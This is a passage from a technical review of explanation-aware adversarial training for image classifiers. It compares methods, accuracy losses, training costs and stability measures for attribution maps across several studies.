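S is any smooth attribution map and D any smooth measure of difference. T is a target map, normally the map of the original image, but it could also come from a dataset with known correct explanations. The templates differ mainly in that one computes the classification loss on clean images and the other on perturbed images. Setting λ = 0 in the template with perturbed images gives adversarial training. The template with clean images gives IG-NORM if S is Integrated Gradients with x as the baseline and D is the 1-norm. ART's penalty also fits, but only with a target of zero, so D no longer compares two maps.

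Ivankay and colleagues used the templates to build two methods: AAT, which uses clean images, and AdvAAT, which uses perturbed ones. Both use Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the map a user would normally see. The penalty is (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the perturbation. The penalty is 0 if the pattern is unchanged and 1 if it is reversed. For the nine-pixel maps used earlier to explain top-k intersection, r is −0.02 and the penalty is 0.51. They use Pearson correlation in place of top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation, which change in jumps and so have no useful gradient. The attack uses the second derivative of softplus, but the maps still come from the ReLU network.

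### Penalising curvature without an attack

All the methods so far search for a harmful perturbation before each update. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, avoid this by penalising the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which limits how far a short perturbation can move the gradient map. Since the Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere, they use an approximation to the Hessian of the loss:

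H ≈ W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, and each column of W is the gradient of one class score. For two classes with score gradients w₁ and w₂, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖², where p is now the probability of one class.

This is the curvature that comes from turning class scores into probabilities. The approximation treats w₁ and w₂ as fixed, so it misses their abrupt changes when a ReLU unit switches on or off. Such a switch turned the map by 90 degrees in the two-unit example of Dombrowski and colleagues. The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99.

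On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that the method made maps more stable than ordinary training did on nearly every measure, and about as stable as adversarial training did, without a significant loss of accuracy. IG-NORM gave the most stable maps in their comparison, but it had much lower accuracy and took much longer to train. It was also so sensitive to the initial weights that Wang and colleagues reported the best of several attempts. Curvature penalties are still used, for example in the 2026 comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues.

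### How much accuracy did they lose?

The table gives clean accuracy and top-k intersection, in per cent, for ordinary training (Ord.), adversarial training (Adv.) and explanation-aware training (Expl.). For explanation-aware training, Chen and colleagues used IG-SUM-NORM, Singh and colleagues used ART, and Ivankay and colleagues used AAT. The datasets include images of German traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and 17 kinds of flower (Flower). Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. The table leaves out Wang and colleagues, whose main comparison uses cosine distances between maps.

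| Source | Dataset | Accuracy, Ord. | Accuracy, Adv. | Accuracy, Expl. | Top-k, Ord. | Top-k, Adv. | Top-k, Expl. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 46.6 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 72.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | GTSRB | 98.6 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Flower | 86.8 | 83.8 | 82.4 | 8.1 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
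| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 89.8 | 40.3 | 69.0 | 92.9 |
| Singh and colleagues | SVHN | 95.7 | 92.8 | 95.5 | 60.4 | 39.7 | 61.4 |
| Singh and colleagues | GTSRB | 99.4 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 68.7 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | Flower | 93.9 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 38.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, small network | MNIST | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 46.6 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, small network | Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 81.5 |
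| Sarkar and colleagues, small network | GTSRB | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, small network | Flower | 86.8 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 8.1 | 55.9 | 69.5 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, large network | GTSRB | 99.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, large network | Flower | 93.9 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 38.2 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 43 | 52 | 76 |
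| Ivankay and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 91.5 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 43 | 71 | 80 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 80.3 | 73.7 | 17 | 66 | 86 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | GTSRB | 98.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 39 | 72 | 75 |
| Ivankay and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 89.1 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 8 | 81 | 91 |

Only figures from the same source are comparable, because networks and attacks differ between sources. Adversarial training on Flower gave a top-k intersection of 55.9% with the network of Chen and colleagues and 80.8% with the larger one of Singh and colleagues, a larger difference than most of those between methods. Copying results from one paper into another can also hide a loss of accuracy. Ivankay and colleagues list ART's published accuracy of 89.8% on CIFAR-10 beside 89.9% for their own ordinary network, a difference of only 0.1 points. ART's accuracy was 5.4 points lower than that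 of the ordinary network Singh and colleagues trained.

Sarkar and colleagues took their baselines from the two earlier papers. They call the top-k figures medians, but Chen and colleagues call the same figures averages, so the size of the improvement over IG-SUM-NORM is somewhat uncertain.

Several of the accuracy losses are small. ART lost 0.2 points on SVHN, AAT lost 0.7 on Restricted ImageNet, and no method lost more than about a point on MNIST. ART's small loss on SVHN is less impressive because top-k intersection rose by only one point, although Kendall's correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Chen and colleagues' method lost 4.4 points on Flower, but the test set has only 136 images, so the difference is six images.

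Other losses are substantial. Chen and colleagues' test accuracy fell by 5.4 points on Fashion-MNIST, or about 540 more mistakes in 10,000 images, though they describe the drop as very small. When a classifier is very accurate, even a modest drop can multiply its errors. On GTSRB, the fall from 98.6% to 95.7% tripled the error rate. The largest loss in the table is AAT's 16.2 points on CIFAR-10.

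The effect on accuracy can also depend on the network. Singh and colleagues used ART to train networks on photographs of 200 bird species, with a smaller perturbation limit of 2 out of 255. A ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points of accuracy, while a VGG network gained 1.6.

### Where did the accuracy go?

Much of the accuracy loss seems to come from training the network to classify perturbed images, which adversarial training does too. With the small network, Sarkar and colleagues report accuracies within a percentage point of adversarial training on all four datasets. Their extra penalties made the attribution maps much more stable with almost no further loss of accuracy. But a user who switches from an ordinary network still loses the full difference in accuracy.

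Comparing AAT with AdvAAT is a more direct test, because both use the same maps and the same measure of change. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT had an accuracy of 88.4% and AdvAAT 80.2%, with top-k intersections of 91% and 90%. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies were 89.8% and 86.7%, again with nearly equal stability. This supports the idea that computing the classification loss on clean images avoids part of the loss of accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two methods used different values of λ. AAT also left its predictions almost unprotected against attacks, with a robust accuracy of 0.02% on Restricted ImageNet.

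CIFAR-10 is an exception to this pattern. AAT lost even more accuracy there than adversarial training did, although its classification loss used clean images. The perturbation limit was three times as large as on Restricted ImageNet, and λ was 2 instead of 1.5. Either difference could have contributed, and so could poor optimisation.

IG-NORM may have been poorly optimised, since its attribution penalty was still large when training stopped. On MNIST the penalty was between 10 and 20, while the classification loss was typically about 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the network architecture may be unsuited to stable attribution. Deeper networks made training very unstable. The large penalty is consistent with either explanation, because a network that cannot produce stable maps would still have one even with a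 perfect optimiser.

If the classification loss of 1 is the average cross-entropy per image, the network typically gave the correct digit a probability of only about 37%, but it classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. A limit on curvature would produce such small margins.

Stability scores also depend on a network's starting weights. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks with seven ways of setting the initial weights and measured top-k intersection for gradient maps. It ranged from 9% to 27% with ordinary training, from 11% to 40% with adversarial training and from 30% to 39% with AAT. Clean accuracy across all these networks ranged from 98.3% to 99.2%. A ten-point difference in top-k intersection between two single networks may therefore come from their starting weights.

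The choice of λ also affects stability and accuracy. In ART, raising λ to about 0.75 made the maps more stable. Raising it further had little effect on stability, but clean accuracy began to fall. Chen and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for their attribution term and kept whichever gave the most stable maps, so a smaller weight might have preserved more accuracy.

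## Why does this training take longer?

In ordinary training, each update takes two passes through the network. The forward pass (F) computes the class scores and the loss, and the backward pass (Bθ) computes how the loss changes with each parameter. Each step of an attack needs another forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels (Bx). Penalising a gradient map also requires differentiating through the gradient calculation, which takes a backward pass that needs more computation (Bθx).

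### Counting the passes in one update

Mehrpanah and colleagues give these counts for the methods they compared:

| Method | Passes per update | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with any learning rate | F + Bθ | 2 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | F + Bθ | 2 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | F + Bx + Bθx | 3 |
| Adversarial training with one attack step | 2F + Bx + Bθ | 4 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the parameters instead of the image | 2F + 2Bθ | 4 |

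The curvature penalty adds only one pass, yet training with it took about four times as long as ordinary training. Some passes need more computation than others. In a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, F and Bx take one multiplication each. Bθ takes two, because it computes the gradient for the weights and also carries the gradient back to the previous layer. Bθx takes four, because it differentiates the multiplications in both F and Bx, at two each. Ordinary training uses F and Bθ, so it needs three multiplications per layer, while the curvature penalty uses F, Bx and Bθx, so it needs six. This rough estimate explains a factor of two. The rest probably comes from memory use and from software optimised mainly for ordinary training.

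Each attack step in adversarial training takes a forward pass (F) and a backward pass to the input (Bx). The parameter update then takes another forward pass and a backward pass to the parameters (Bθ). With K attack steps, the total is K(F + Bx) + F + Bθ, or 2K + 2 passes. Seven steps therefore take 16 passes, eight times as many as ordinary training.

Robust Attribution Regularization multiplies the count again, because it approximates Integrated Gradients by a sum over m points. Each point needs a forward pass, a backward pass to the pixels and another backward pass through that gradient. An attack of K steps therefore takes 3Km passes. The update uses 50 points, which adds 150 passes, and the classification loss on the clean image adds 2. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 40 attack steps with 10 points each, so one update of IG-NORM takes

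3 × 40 × 10 + 3 × 50 + 2 = 1,352 passes

The same calculation for their other datasets gives:

| Dataset | Attack steps | Points per attack step | Passes, ordinary | Passes, adversarial | Passes, IG-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 10 | 2 | 82 | 1,352 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 10 | 2 | 42 | 752 |
| GTSRB and Flower | 7 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 257 |

IG-NORM needs 16 to 18 times as many passes as adversarial training. Using more updates can further widen the gap with ordinary training. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 25,000 updates for ordinary training and 100,000 each for adversarial training and IG-NORM. In total, ordinary training took 50,000 passes and IG-NORM took about 135 million, 2,700 times as many.

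Chen and colleagues used no more than 10 points in the attack because they found that it took most of the training time. If the attack used 50 points, as the rest of the update does, each MNIST update would take 6,152 passes instead of 1,352. On GTSRB and Flower, the attack is short, so the rest of the update accounts for more than half of the 257 passes. Reducing the points in that part from 50 to 10 would save 120 passes per update, nearly half the total on GTSRB and Flower but only about 9% on MNIST.

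Explanation-aware training takes much less computation without Integrated Gradients. ART, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses the gradient maps of two classes instead. Each of its three attack steps takes one forward pass, two backward passes to compute the maps and a third backward pass to differentiate through them. The update takes the same four passes, plus two for the classification loss. The total is 18 passes, close to the 16 needed for adversarial training with seven attack steps.

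### Memory

A backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, so the program has to keep them in memory. If it then differentiates through the gradient, it must also keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass, which roughly doubles the memory needed. Mehrpanah and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using explicit curvature penalties on large models.

Attack steps take time but little memory. Each step starts from the image the previous one produced, so the steps cannot run in parallel, but the program can discard one step's intermediate results before starting the next. Integration points are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory can handle them all at once. For a batch of 50 MNIST images with 50 points each, it would process 2,500 images together. Computing second derivatives doubles the memory needed, so the intermediate results take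 about 100 times as much memory as in ordinary training. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so processing all the points at once quickly becomes impractical for larger images.

A program can save memory by processing the points one at a time. To penalise the 1-norm, it first computes the whole map and records the sign of each score. It then goes through the points again and adds up their contributions to the update. This takes five passes per point instead of three.

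### Measured times on CIFAR-10

Pass counts give only a rough idea of training time. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) timed several methods in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. They used a small network, ResNet20, on a computer with two GPUs, and computed the explanations with Grad-CAM, which is fast because its gradients only have to reach the last convolutional layer.

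Their adversarial training used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, and took 91 seconds. The explanation-aware version took 607 seconds and used an attack designed both to change the predicted class and to make the attribution map highlight a square.

Hahnemann and colleagues used 7 attack steps for the ordinary version and 200 for the explanation-aware one. They chose 200 after testing between 5 and 500 steps. The network's accuracy under attack levelled off quickly, but the map needed at least 200 steps to get as close to the square as it could. An attack on the prediction only has to give a wrong class the highest score, whereas this attack also had to bring every region of the map close to its target value.

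The explanation attack also took smaller steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by at most 0.031. The prediction attack changed pixels by 0.0078 per step and could reach this limit in 4 steps, while the explanation attack used steps of 0.001 and needed 31. Each step of the explanation attack also took more computation, because the program had to compute the map and differentiate through it.

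The explanation-aware version used 29 times as many attack steps per image as the ordinary one but took only 6.7 times as long. One reason is probably its larger batch size of 1,000 images, compared with 128. It processed the 40,000 training images in 40 batches with 200 attack steps each, or 8,000 consecutive steps, while the ordinary version used 313 batches with 7 steps each, or 2,191. GPUs usually process large batches more efficiently, so the difference in time could be larger at equal batch sizes.

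### Why time per epoch is misleading

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. Hahnemann and colleagues also timed two methods that don't use a worst-case attack. CRC, from *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022), compares the maps of an image and a randomly perturbed copy, and took 120 seconds. ATEX perturbs images at right angles to their gradient and took 757 seconds.

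Hahnemann and colleagues state that the ATEX time is per epoch. They don't give the unit for the other methods, but they plot all the times on the same axis, so these are probably per epoch too. On this reading, multiplying by the number of epochs gives:

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total in seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91 | 10 | 910 | 15 minutes |
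| Its explanation-aware version | 607 | 3 | 1,821 | 30 minutes |
| CRC | 120 | 200 | 24,000 | 6.7 hours |
| ATEX | 757 | 200 | 151,400 | 42 hours |

CRC takes only a third longer per epoch than adversarial training, but 26 times as long in total. The explanation-aware version takes five times as long per epoch as CRC, but less than a tenth of CRC's total time.

The total time for the explanation-aware version is the least certain. Hahnemann and colleagues describe 3 epochs for each trial in their search for good settings and 3 more for the best trials, but they list 10 epochs in their appendix. Ten epochs would take 6,070 seconds (1.7 hours), 6.7 times as long as adversarial training rather than twice as long. All four methods also start from a network already trained normally for 200 epochs, which the table doesn't include.

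The totals for CRC and ATEX are based on 200 epochs, a number Hahnemann and colleagues took from earlier work, and fewer might have been enough. The program could also split the attacks used in adversarial training between the two GPUs, but it could not do this for ATEX. On a single GPU, the explanation-aware version could take up to twice as long, about 1,200 seconds per epoch, and ATEX would then be faster per epoch.

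### The cost of finding good settings

Most methods for stabilising maps also add a setting to tune. Mehrpanah and colleagues list only the learning rate for their own method, but one further setting for each of the alternatives. With five candidate values per setting, a full search over two settings takes 25 training runs, compared with 5 for one setting. If each run also takes four times as long, the search takes 20 times as much training time.

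Hahnemann and colleagues ran 30 trials of three epochs each to tune the weights in their explanation-aware version of PGD training. At 607 seconds per epoch, this takes about 15 hours. Their explanation-aware version of TRADES has more weights to tune, so they ran 60 trials, which take about 29 hours at 589 seconds per epoch. They repeated these searches for different attack goals and for three starting networks. For ordinary adversarial training, they used published settings, so the comparison leaves out whatever time it took to find those settings.

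Testing the networks took even more computation. An attack with poor settings makes a network look more robust than it is, so Hahnemann and colleagues searched for new attack settings for each of the 435 models they trained. Each search ran 100 trials of 500 attack steps each. If every trial used 2,000 images, as in their earlier searches, one search took 100 million attack steps on single images, compared with 8 million for one epoch of explanation-aware training.

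They estimate that repeating the whole study would take about 16,320 GPU-hours on A100s, a type of data-centre GPU. This is 680 days on one GPU, or an average of 37.5 hours per model. Most of that time goes into the attack searches, so these figures don't show how long it takes to train one robust classifier. But a researcher who wants to show convincingly that a classifier is robust has to run such searches too.

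### What the cheaper methods give up

The cheapest form of Robust Attribution Regularization approximates the integral with a single point. Each pixel's contribution is then its change in value times the gradient of the loss at the original image. The 1-norm of these contributions is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε, which gives

max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ≈ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

The program can compute this directly, without an attack, so an update on MNIST takes 3 passes instead of 1,352. Chen and colleagues point out that the result is input gradient regularisation, a method from 1992. The curvature penalty that Mehrpanah and colleagues timed is closely related, since it penalises the squared length of an input gradient.

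The approximation measures only the size of the gradient at the original image, not how the gradient changes nearby. A network could have small gradients whose direction still changes sharply when the image is perturbed. The penalty can still work well in practice. On Imagenette, it reduced the attribution sensitivity of ResNet-50 from 0.61 to 0.11.

CRC replaces the attack with a random perturbation, so its penalty needs about 6 passes per update, 3 for each of the two images. But a random perturbation rarely points in the direction that changes the gradient map most. For example, suppose the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest are zero. The worst perturbation of length 1 then changes the map by 10, while a random one of the same length typically changes it by 10/√3,072, or about 0.18.

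Training on random perturbations may leave the directions that move the attribution map most almost unchanged, because the average squared movement is proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Suppose that one eigenvalue is 10 and the other 3,071 are 1. Reducing the largest to 1 cuts the worst-case movement by a factor of ten but lowers the average squared movement by only 3%. If the eigenvalues are all similar, random perturbations move the map nearly as much as the worst one, so little is lost by training on them instead.

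*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* argues that reducing the distance between two gradients, or the size of the Hessian, may not make attributions robust. For example, shrinking both gradients reduces the distance between them without making the length-normalised map any more stable. CRC therefore also uses the cosine similarity between the maps.

ATEX perturbs images at right angles to the gradient, which resembles an attack that preserves the prediction. But there are thousands of such directions, and the one ATEX uses may not be the one that changes the attribution map most. In tests by Hahnemann and colleagues, both ATEX and CRC protected explanations less well than ordinary adversarial training did.

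A 2024 doctoral thesis at Western University in Canada introduced an objective called "cross entropy of attacks". The thesis reports that training on images was 2 to 10 times faster than with earlier explanation-aware penalties, and that top-k intersection was 3.5% to 6.2% higher. However, IG-NORM takes about 128 times as many passes as ordinary training on GTSRB, so a method ten times faster than IG-NORM could still take about 13 times as long as ordinary training.

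The same thesis describes other ways to save time, including one-step attacks, a mixture of ordinary and robust training, and a more efficient calculation of Integrated Gradients. These made training 2 to 6 times faster. However, a one-step attack is less likely to find the worst perturbation, and mixing in ordinary training leaves fewer updates aimed at stable maps.

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, so the objective's name suggests that it trains the network to classify attacked images correctly, without a separate penalty on the map. If so, the update needs no second derivatives, which would reduce the number of passes from 257 to 107 with the GTSRB settings of Chen and colleagues. However, the loss would not directly measure whether the map has changed, so stable explanations would have to come from learning to classify perturbed images.

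## Does ordinary adversarial training already stabilise explanations?

Ordinary adversarial training penalises only wrong predictions, yet in most of the experiments from 2019 and 2020 it also made attribution maps more stable. Singh and colleagues, for example, found that it raised top-k intersection on CIFAR-10 from 40% to 69%. If adversarial training is enough on its own, a separate penalty on the map isn't worth its extra training time. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is usually enough. Two other studies are less encouraging, but they measure stability in different ways.

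### The KIT comparison

Hahnemann and colleagues took three ResNet20 networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57%, and fine-tuned copies of them with five existing defences. Three of these, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, are forms of ordinary adversarial training and never use an attribution map. PGD-AT is the standard version. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. MART trains on perturbed images and adds a similar penalty, multiplied by one minus the predicted probability of the correct class, which gives more weight to images where that probability is low. The other two defences, ATEX and CRC, are designed specifically to protect explanations.

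They also built an explanation-aware version of each form of adversarial training. X-PGD-AT penalises the mean squared difference between the perturbed image's Grad-CAM map and the original network's map of the clean image. X-TRADES uses one penalty to keep the clean image's map close to the original network's and another to keep the perturbed image's map close to the clean image's. X-MART also uses two penalties and weights one of them in the style of MART. They adapted Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR) to Grad-CAM by penalising the difference between the maps of an image and its perturbed copy.

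The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Some kept the predicted class but changed the map, either to highlight a square or to differ as much as possible from the original. Others changed both, or changed the class and kept the map so that a person checking the explanation would notice nothing. The explanation-aware methods were trained on the same type of attack that was later used to test them.

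The fooling rate is the share of test images for which the attack succeeds, meaning that the mean squared difference between the map and the target square is below 0.084. Hahnemann and colleagues chose this threshold because it best separated the sample maps that seven people judged close to the target from those they judged not close.

They also had to fix the attack, which was meant to change the class and the map together. At first they maximised the classification loss, but it grew so large that it outweighed the part of the objective concerned with the map. The fooling rate on undefended networks was only 22.6%, which would have made them look fairly robust. When they aimed for the most probable wrong class instead, the rate rose to 99.3%.

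### Attacks that preserve the class

The differences were largest when the attack left the predicted class unchanged and tried to produce the square. The last column gives robust accuracy against a separate attack that targeted only the prediction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 45.5% |
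| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 41.2% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 49.1% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 10.6% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 9.9% |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 8.5% |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 16.2% |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 21.7% |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 9.6% |

Hahnemann and colleagues report fooling rates of 0% for PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. Of the six methods that deal with explanations directly, only X-TRADES also had a rate of 0%.

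A low fooling rate means only that the maps did not come to resemble the square. The untargeted attack matters because the maps could still have changed in other ways. On undefended networks, the original and attacked maps had a correlation of −0.47, so bright regions tended to become dark. On networks trained with PGD-AT, TRADES or MART, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.89. The maps of most images therefore stayed similar, but the standard deviation was over 0.2, so some may have changed a lot.

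PGD-AT gained this stability but lost almost 16 points of accuracy, which nearly tripled its error rate. X-TRADES lost less than 4 points and had an equally low fooling rate, but its predictions were almost unprotected. Its attacked maps also came closer to the square, with an average squared difference of 0.149 compared with 0.193 for PGD-AT. X-TRADES may still be the better choice for a user who worries only about attacks on the explanation.

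The robust accuracies are probably overestimates. PGD-AT's accuracy was 45.5% under the attack on the prediction alone, but only 35.0% under the attack that also had to preserve the attribution map. The simpler attack could have used the same perturbations, so it must have missed some that would have changed the prediction. The gaps for TRADES and MART are similar in size.

### Why did the specialised methods fail?

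RAR, X-PGD-AT and X-MART seem to have failed because of the attack used in training, not because of the penalty on the attribution map. In this part of the comparison, the three methods trained on images that an attack had pushed towards the correct class while changing the map. The classification loss on such images is low, so it does little to make the network robust. X-PGD-AT classified 100% of the attacked test images correctly but only 71.0% of the clean ones. It may have learned to recognise the perturbation, which indicates the correct class, instead of the object.

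Hahnemann and colleagues also tested each method against attacks it had not been trained on, and these results look very different. The table shows the same four methods trained on attacks that change the class and produce the square, then tested against the earlier class-preserving attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | 82.1% | 0.4% | 34.3% |
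| X-PGD-AT | 77.8% | 1.3% | 32.6% |
| X-MART | 80.4% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| X-TRADES | 81.4% | 0.0% | 36.2% |

All four now resist the attack and have higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT. Learning to classify images that could actually fool the classifier appears to protect Grad-CAM maps, with or without a penalty on the map. The fooling rates therefore show that explanation-aware training needs the right training attack, not that it is harmful.

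It is harder to tell whether the penalty helps. The explanation-aware methods kept more clean accuracy than PGD-AT but had lower robust accuracy, so they may have trained less strongly against attacks on the prediction. Hahnemann and colleagues tuned these methods partly for clean accuracy, but used published settings for PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. A TRADES network with a smaller weight on its robustness term might also reach 82% clean accuracy. Testing this would be useful because the explanation-aware versions took more than six times as long per epoch.

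The study's main limit is that it tested only one small network architecture, one dataset of 32 × 32 images and one attribution method. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to larger models but did not test this. They had submitted the paper to the IEEE, but it was still awaiting peer review when KIT released it. The study's attacks are a strength, however, because the researchers searched for attack settings afresh for every network.

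### Steadier under noise, less stable relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion about adversarial training. They compared it with ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using vanilla-gradient maps and Integrated Gradients. For each dataset, they averaged their measures of explanation quality over 1,000 test images that all the networks classified correctly.

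Adversarial training made the maps sparser, with most of the attribution in fewer pixels. Bhusal and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same score and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all the attribution. A four-pixel map with scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an index of 0.45. For vanilla-gradient maps, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette.

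The maps also became steadier when random noise changed the image but not the predicted class. The measure here was structural similarity, which compares the local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. Up to this point, the results agree with those from KIT. The disagreement comes from a third measure, Relative Output Stability (ROS):

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(m − m′)/m‖ / ‖z − z′‖

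Here m and m′ are the maps of the image and its perturbed copy x′, and z and z′ are their class scores. The division by m is pixel by pixel, x′ must have the same predicted class as the original image, and a small minimum keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Lower values are better. In the next table, G stands for adversarial training with an added smoothing block.

| Dataset | Map | Ordinary | Adversarial | G |
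|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Vanilla gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vanilla gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | Vanilla gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training worsened ROS in all six cases, but the maps themselves may not have moved more. ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training tends to shrink the denominator because it is designed to keep the outputs steady. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 6 in relative terms and its class scores by 3, which gives a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 3 and 1, the ratio rises to 3 even though the map moves half as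 much.

Sparsity can raise ROS too. If a pixel's score goes from 0.5 to 0.51, its relative change is 0.02. If the score goes from 0.001 to 0.011, the absolute change is the same but the relative change is 10. Sparse maps have many pixels with scores near zero, so changes too small to see on a heatmap can dominate ROS. ROS is useful for checking whether explanations change only as much as the outputs do, but it is a poor measure of attribution robustness, which concerns only the change in the map.

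The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | G | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | G | 80.8% | 53.9% |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% |
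| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Imagenette | G | 66.6% | 13.5% |

The 25.5-point drop in clean accuracy on Imagenette is surprising because the perturbation limit was only 1/255. On CIFAR-10 the limit was about 25 times larger, but accuracy fell by only 10.4 points. Bhusal and colleagues kept the ordinary network's other training settings, which may have suited adversarial training poorly on Imagenette. The attack's step size was also twice the perturbation limit, so the attack could do little more than jump between the extremes. Robust accuracy was only 12.2%, so the large loss of clean accuracy brought very little protection.

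### Smoothing the feature maps

To improve ROS, Bhusal and colleagues inserted a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. If A is the stack of feature maps at that point, the block computes

output = A + C(blur(A))

The blur replaces each value with a weighted average over its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, separately in every feature map. C is a learned layer that mixes the blurred maps at each position, and adding A back preserves the fine detail. The blur is meant to dampen sharp local jumps in the features, which can make the gradient change abruptly. The network then goes through adversarial training as before, without a penalty on the attribution map.

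For vanilla-gradient maps, the block reversed about 65% of the increase in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on Imagenette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10. It also made maps more stable under noise, most clearly on Imagenette, and barely changed sparsity. Clean accuracy rose slightly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell another 4.2 points on Imagenette, to almost 30 points below ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raised the ROS of vanilla-gradient maps by 0.22. Adding the smoothing block after the first residual block reduced this increase to 0.21, but adding it after the second or third gave slightly worse results, with increases of 0.23 and 0.24.

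These differences are small enough to be chance, and a further test suggests that some of them are. Bhusal and colleagues replaced their Gaussian blur with a plain average. A Gaussian blur normally gives the centre more weight than its neighbours, but theirs is almost a plain average already, because their formula sets its width from the size of the image and makes it far wider than the 3 × 3 window. For a 32-pixel image, the nine weights all lie between 0.110 and 0.114, compared with 0.111 for a plain average. Yet the ROS of vanilla-gradient maps on Imagenette was 2.77 with one filter and 2.52 with the other. This gap of 0.25 is larger than the 0.14 effect of adversarial training. It probably reflects random differences between training runs, but the study doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, which would be needed to confirm this.

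Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate vanilla-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They did not know which network had produced each map.

| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as clearest |
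|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

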